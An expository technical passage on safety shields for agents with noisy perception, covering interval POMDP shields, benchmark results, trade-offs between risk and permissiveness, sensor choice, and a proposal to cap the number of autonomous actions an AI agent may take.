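Designers rarely know how often a perception system makes each error, so they must estimate it. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* does this from labelled data. For each true state $s$, the method runs the perception network on $n_s$ images from that state and counts how many the network classifies as $z$. The proportion estimates $O(z \mid s)$, but it can be misleading when $n_s$ is small. The method therefore calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true probability with at least a chosen level of confidence, whatever the sample size.

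All the intervals have to be correct at once. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities. A model with 16 states and 16 observations has 256 intervals, so for 95% confidence that all are correct, each may have only about a 0.0002 probability of being wrong.

Suppose the network never mistook one particular state for another in 1,000 images. At that level of confidence, the interval for this error runs from 0 to

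$$1 - 0.0001^{1/1000} \approx 0.009,$$

so the error could still occur in 0.9% of images. More images would lower the upper end, but no finite number brings it to 0. A designer who relies on data alone therefore can't exclude any error, and has to allow for every reading in every state. Excluding an error takes some other kind of argument, such as one about how the sensor is built.

### How the shield uses the intervals

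The shield starts from a list $\Omega(s)$ of the actions that would be acceptable if the agent knew it was in state $s$. In the corridor, this list contains only "right" for cell 1, only "left" for cell 3, and both moves for cell 2. During a run, the shield keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. These bounds describe a set of beliefs, called an envelope. Each step then goes as follows:

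1. The agent acts and receives a reading.
2. The shield computes new bounds, wide enough to include every belief that Bayes' rule could produce from the old envelope with any error probabilities inside the intervals.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability, over all beliefs in the envelope, that the action is acceptable in the true state.
4. It permits the action if that lowest probability is at least a threshold $\beta$.

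In the paper's worked example, an agent is in state 1 with probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise in state 2. It receives a reading that has probability 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new probability of state 1 comes from the least favourable values:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54.$$

The most favourable values give 0.87. If an action is acceptable only in state 1, the shield permits it for $\beta = 0.5$ and blocks it for $\beta = 0.6$.

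Step 2 uses linear programming, which can't directly handle the products and division in Bayes' rule. The method replaces the products with linear bounds and rescales the variables to remove the division. This can make the envelope wider than necessary, but never too narrow. So if the intervals are correct, the shield never permits an action that fails to meet the threshold, though it may block some that do.

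With $\beta = 1$, the shield would permit an action only if it was acceptable in every state that might be the true one. After a noisy reading there is often no such action, so the designer sets $\beta$ below 1 and accepts some risk at every step. The guarantee is then the weaker one described at the start: with high confidence in the data, the agent stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$, where $\gamma$ is the probability that an acceptable action keeps the agent in the safe set. To guarantee a 99% chance of staying safe for 20 steps with $\gamma = 1$, the designer would need $\beta \approx 0.9995$, whereas the experiments used values up to 0.95.

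### Four benchmarks

In all four benchmarks $\gamma$ was 1, so an agent that always knew its state could have stayed safe with probability 1. In TaxiNet, an aircraft uses a camera to follow a runway's centre line, and the error data come from a real perception network. In CartPole, a moving cart balances a pole. Obstacle and Refuel are adapted from the grid models of Carr and colleagues, with different sensors.

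The experiments compared the envelope shield with several others. A single-belief shield uses the best estimates of the error probabilities and ignores the intervals. A sampling shield tracks up to 500 possible beliefs, which takes less computation than the envelope but can miss the worst case. The support-based shield is the kind Carr and colleagues use. Each entry in the table gives the percentages of 200 runs that failed, that got stuck because the shield blocked every action, and that finished safely. Each shield used the threshold at which it failed least often.

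| Benchmark | States | Possible readings | Envelope | Sampling | Single belief | Support-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 | 16 | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 9 / 91 / 0 |
| Obstacle | 50 | 3 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1 / 99 / 0 |
| CartPole | 82 | 82 | infeasible | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 |
| Refuel | 344 | 29 | infeasible | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 84 / 16 | infeasible |

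For TaxiNet, the support-based method found no winning support. A single picture is consistent with several positions that need different steering corrections, so no reachable support has a policy that is certain to keep the aircraft within bounds. This is the correct answer for a designer who wants a probability-one guarantee, because the exact algorithm never misses a winning support, although *Interval POMDP Shielding* presents it as a sign that the method is too coarse. The aircraft could stay safe with perfect perception, so imperfect perception is the only obstacle to a guarantee.

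With the envelope shield, the aircraft finished about half of its runs and failed in a quarter. It failed less often than with the single-belief shield, although the 95% confidence intervals (20–32% and 29–43%, from 200 runs each) overlap slightly. The tables have no results for an unshielded controller, so they don't show how much any of the shields helped.

In Obstacle, 50 states share three readings, and the shields mostly prevented failures by stopping the robot. In CartPole, a reading almost identifies the state, so all the shields that could run did about equally well.

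These experiments leave open whether Refuel has a policy that is safe with probability 1, because the computation was too large. This version of Refuel hides whether the robot has crashed or still has fuel, which produces too many supports to list. The envelope method was also impractical for Refuel, as it already was for CartPole, which has 82 states. Even for TaxiNet, it took 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with 9 microseconds for the single-belief shield.

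Choosing the thresholds to maximise the number of completed runs changes the ranking. In TaxiNet, the single-belief shield then finished 63% of runs safely and failed in 36%, while the envelope shield still finished 53%. In Refuel, a shield that used only the latest reading finished 97% and failed in 3%. Which result is better depends on the consequences of getting stuck. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop and wait for help, but a cart balancing a pole will drop it if the cart stops moving.

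The support-based shield should never fail if its model is correct, yet it failed in 1.5% of CartPole runs. This is probably because its model used the best estimates of the error probabilities, whereas the simulations drew them from the intervals. An error that never occurred in the data could then occur in a run and cause the shield to discard the true state. This can't explain the 9% in TaxiNet, where the shield had no action to permit.

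The guaranteed safety levels were far below the observed ones. With $\beta = 0.95$, the envelope shield guaranteed a 36% probability of avoiding failure over 20 steps in TaxiNet and 28% over 25 steps in Obstacle. In the simulations, 66% and 94% of runs avoided failure, respectively.

### What a shield loses when it allows some risk

A classical shield, which permits only actions that keep the agent inside the winning region, has what Heck and colleagues call strong safety and strong permissiveness. Strong safety means the shielded agent stays within the limit on risk whatever policy it tries to follow. Strong permissiveness means the shield never interferes with a policy that already stays within the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield has both properties, even though the agent sees the state.

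Suppose the limit on risk is 50%, and a fair coin sends an agent to a left or a right room, each with one safe action and one fatal action. An agent that would take the fatal action only in the left room has a 50% risk of dying, as does one that would take it only in the right room, so both are within the limit. An agent that would take the fatal action in whichever room it enters is certain to die.

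Suppose the agent is in the left room and chooses the fatal action. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done in the right room, which the shield can't observe. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that would take it only in the left room, and whose policy is therefore within the limit. If the shield permits the action, it has to block the fatal action in the right room, and so interferes with an agent that would take it only there. With a limit of 0 this conflict doesn't arise, because taking the fatal action in either room breaks the limit, whatever the agent would do in the other.

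Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. An optimistic shield is built on the assumption that the agent would have acted as safely as possible elsewhere. It never interferes with an acceptable policy, but in this example it permits both fatal actions, so the risk can reach 100%. A pessimistic shield is built on the assumption that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere, and it blocks both. A third kind divides the permitted risk in advance, for instance by allowing the fatal action only in the left room. They call such a shield saturated if allowing any additional policy would exceed the risk limit.

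In one experiment, an agent that ignored safety crossed a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. A classical shield allowed 2% of its choices. With a risk limit of 20%, a shield built from records of the agent's behaviour allowed 97%, and the risk was 12.5%. A shield that evaluates each action separately, by how much it raises the risk, does not guarantee that the risk stays within the limit. In a power-management task with a limit of 1%, one such shield let the risk reach 48%.

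The impossibility result is for fully observable models, but these are a special case of POMDPs, so it applies to POMDPs too. A designer who gives up certainty because perception is noisy therefore cannot have both full safety and minimal interference, and has to decide where the agent may use its allowed risk.

### Moving the risk into an assumption

A designer can restore a probability-one guarantee by assuming that some errors are impossible. Under the assumption that the sensor never confuses cell 1 with cell 3, the reading identifies the corridor robot's cell, and its first move is safe. If that assumption is wrong, the 1% risk remains, but the model no longer includes it.

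The size of the moved risk is easy to bound. Suppose a policy is safe on every run on which the assumption holds, and the assumption fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. Then

$$\Pr(\text{failure within } H \text{ steps}) \le H\varepsilon.$$

If the sensor of a robot with spinning wheels errs once in a million steps, the risk over 1,000 steps is at most 0.1%. At one step per second, the robot takes more than 31 million steps in a year, so the bound for a year exceeds 100% and is useless.

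Such an assumption can still be worthwhile because engineers can examine it separately from the policy. For example, a mechanical switch at the end of a track may make a particular confusion physically impossible. Supporting the assumption by testing alone takes a lot of data, since showing with 95% confidence that an error occurs less than once in a million images requires about three million consecutive images without that error.

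Conformal prediction automates a similar assumption. The perception system outputs a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen confidence, so a shield can ignore the others. *Interval POMDP Shielding* tested this on a simulated TaxiNet. At 99.5% confidence, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck. At 95%, no runs got stuck but 75% failed. The confidence level also depends on the images in use resembling the calibration images, and they may not once a controller steers the aircraft into unusual positions.

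### Choosing a better sensor

The most direct remedy for missing information is to add sensors. In *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains*, Zvizdenco, Veiga Bosquetti and colleagues (2026) ask which sensors a designer should install on a limited budget. In their introductory example, an agent starts in a random cell of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the bottom right corner. With a sensor in every cell, it needs 2.25 steps on average. It can match that average with only two sensors, placed in the two cells above the goal. The agent moves right when no sensor detects it and down when one does, so it needs sensors only where its action has to change.

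Finding the best sensors is undecidable in general but becomes decidable if the agent reacts only to its latest observation. Zvizdenco and colleagues report large gains in speed and in the size of problems they can solve. However, their sensors never make errors, and their objective is a low expected number of steps. They cite earlier research that used SAT solvers to choose sensors for qualitative objectives, which include probability-one guarantees.

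Overall accuracy is a poor way to compare sensors for such a guarantee. The sensor that beeps only in cell 1 keeps the corridor robot safe even if its wheels spin. It would still do so if it also beeped by mistake half the time in cell 2, because both moves are safe there. But if the sensor misses cell 1 even once in a million times, silence is possible in every cell and no safe policy exists. The designer has to check that the sensor can never make the errors that would rule out a safe policy.

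### Limiting the number of actions

When no available sensor is good enough, one can still limit how long the agent acts. Even with no sensor, the corridor robot whose wheels may spin can move left and then right from cell 2 without any risk, and only a third move is dangerous. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) proposes a similar limit for advanced AI agents, whose surroundings are too open-ended for anyone to define or observe the full state. An agent could take up to $T$ actions in a row without human involvement once there was enough evidence that all sequences of $T-1$ actions carry very low risk from any normal starting state. Osogami relates this to unobservable Markov decision processes, which are POMDPs without observations. The corridor robot's two-move limit is proven, whereas Osogami's limit would rest on empirical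 evidence and aim for low risk, not zero. A sequence can be dangerous even if all shorter ones are safe. For example, any single move from cell 2 is safe, but two moves left can be fatal. Osogami's argument assumes that the shorter sequences always leave the world in a state where one more action is harmless, and he acknowledges that only empirical study can support this.
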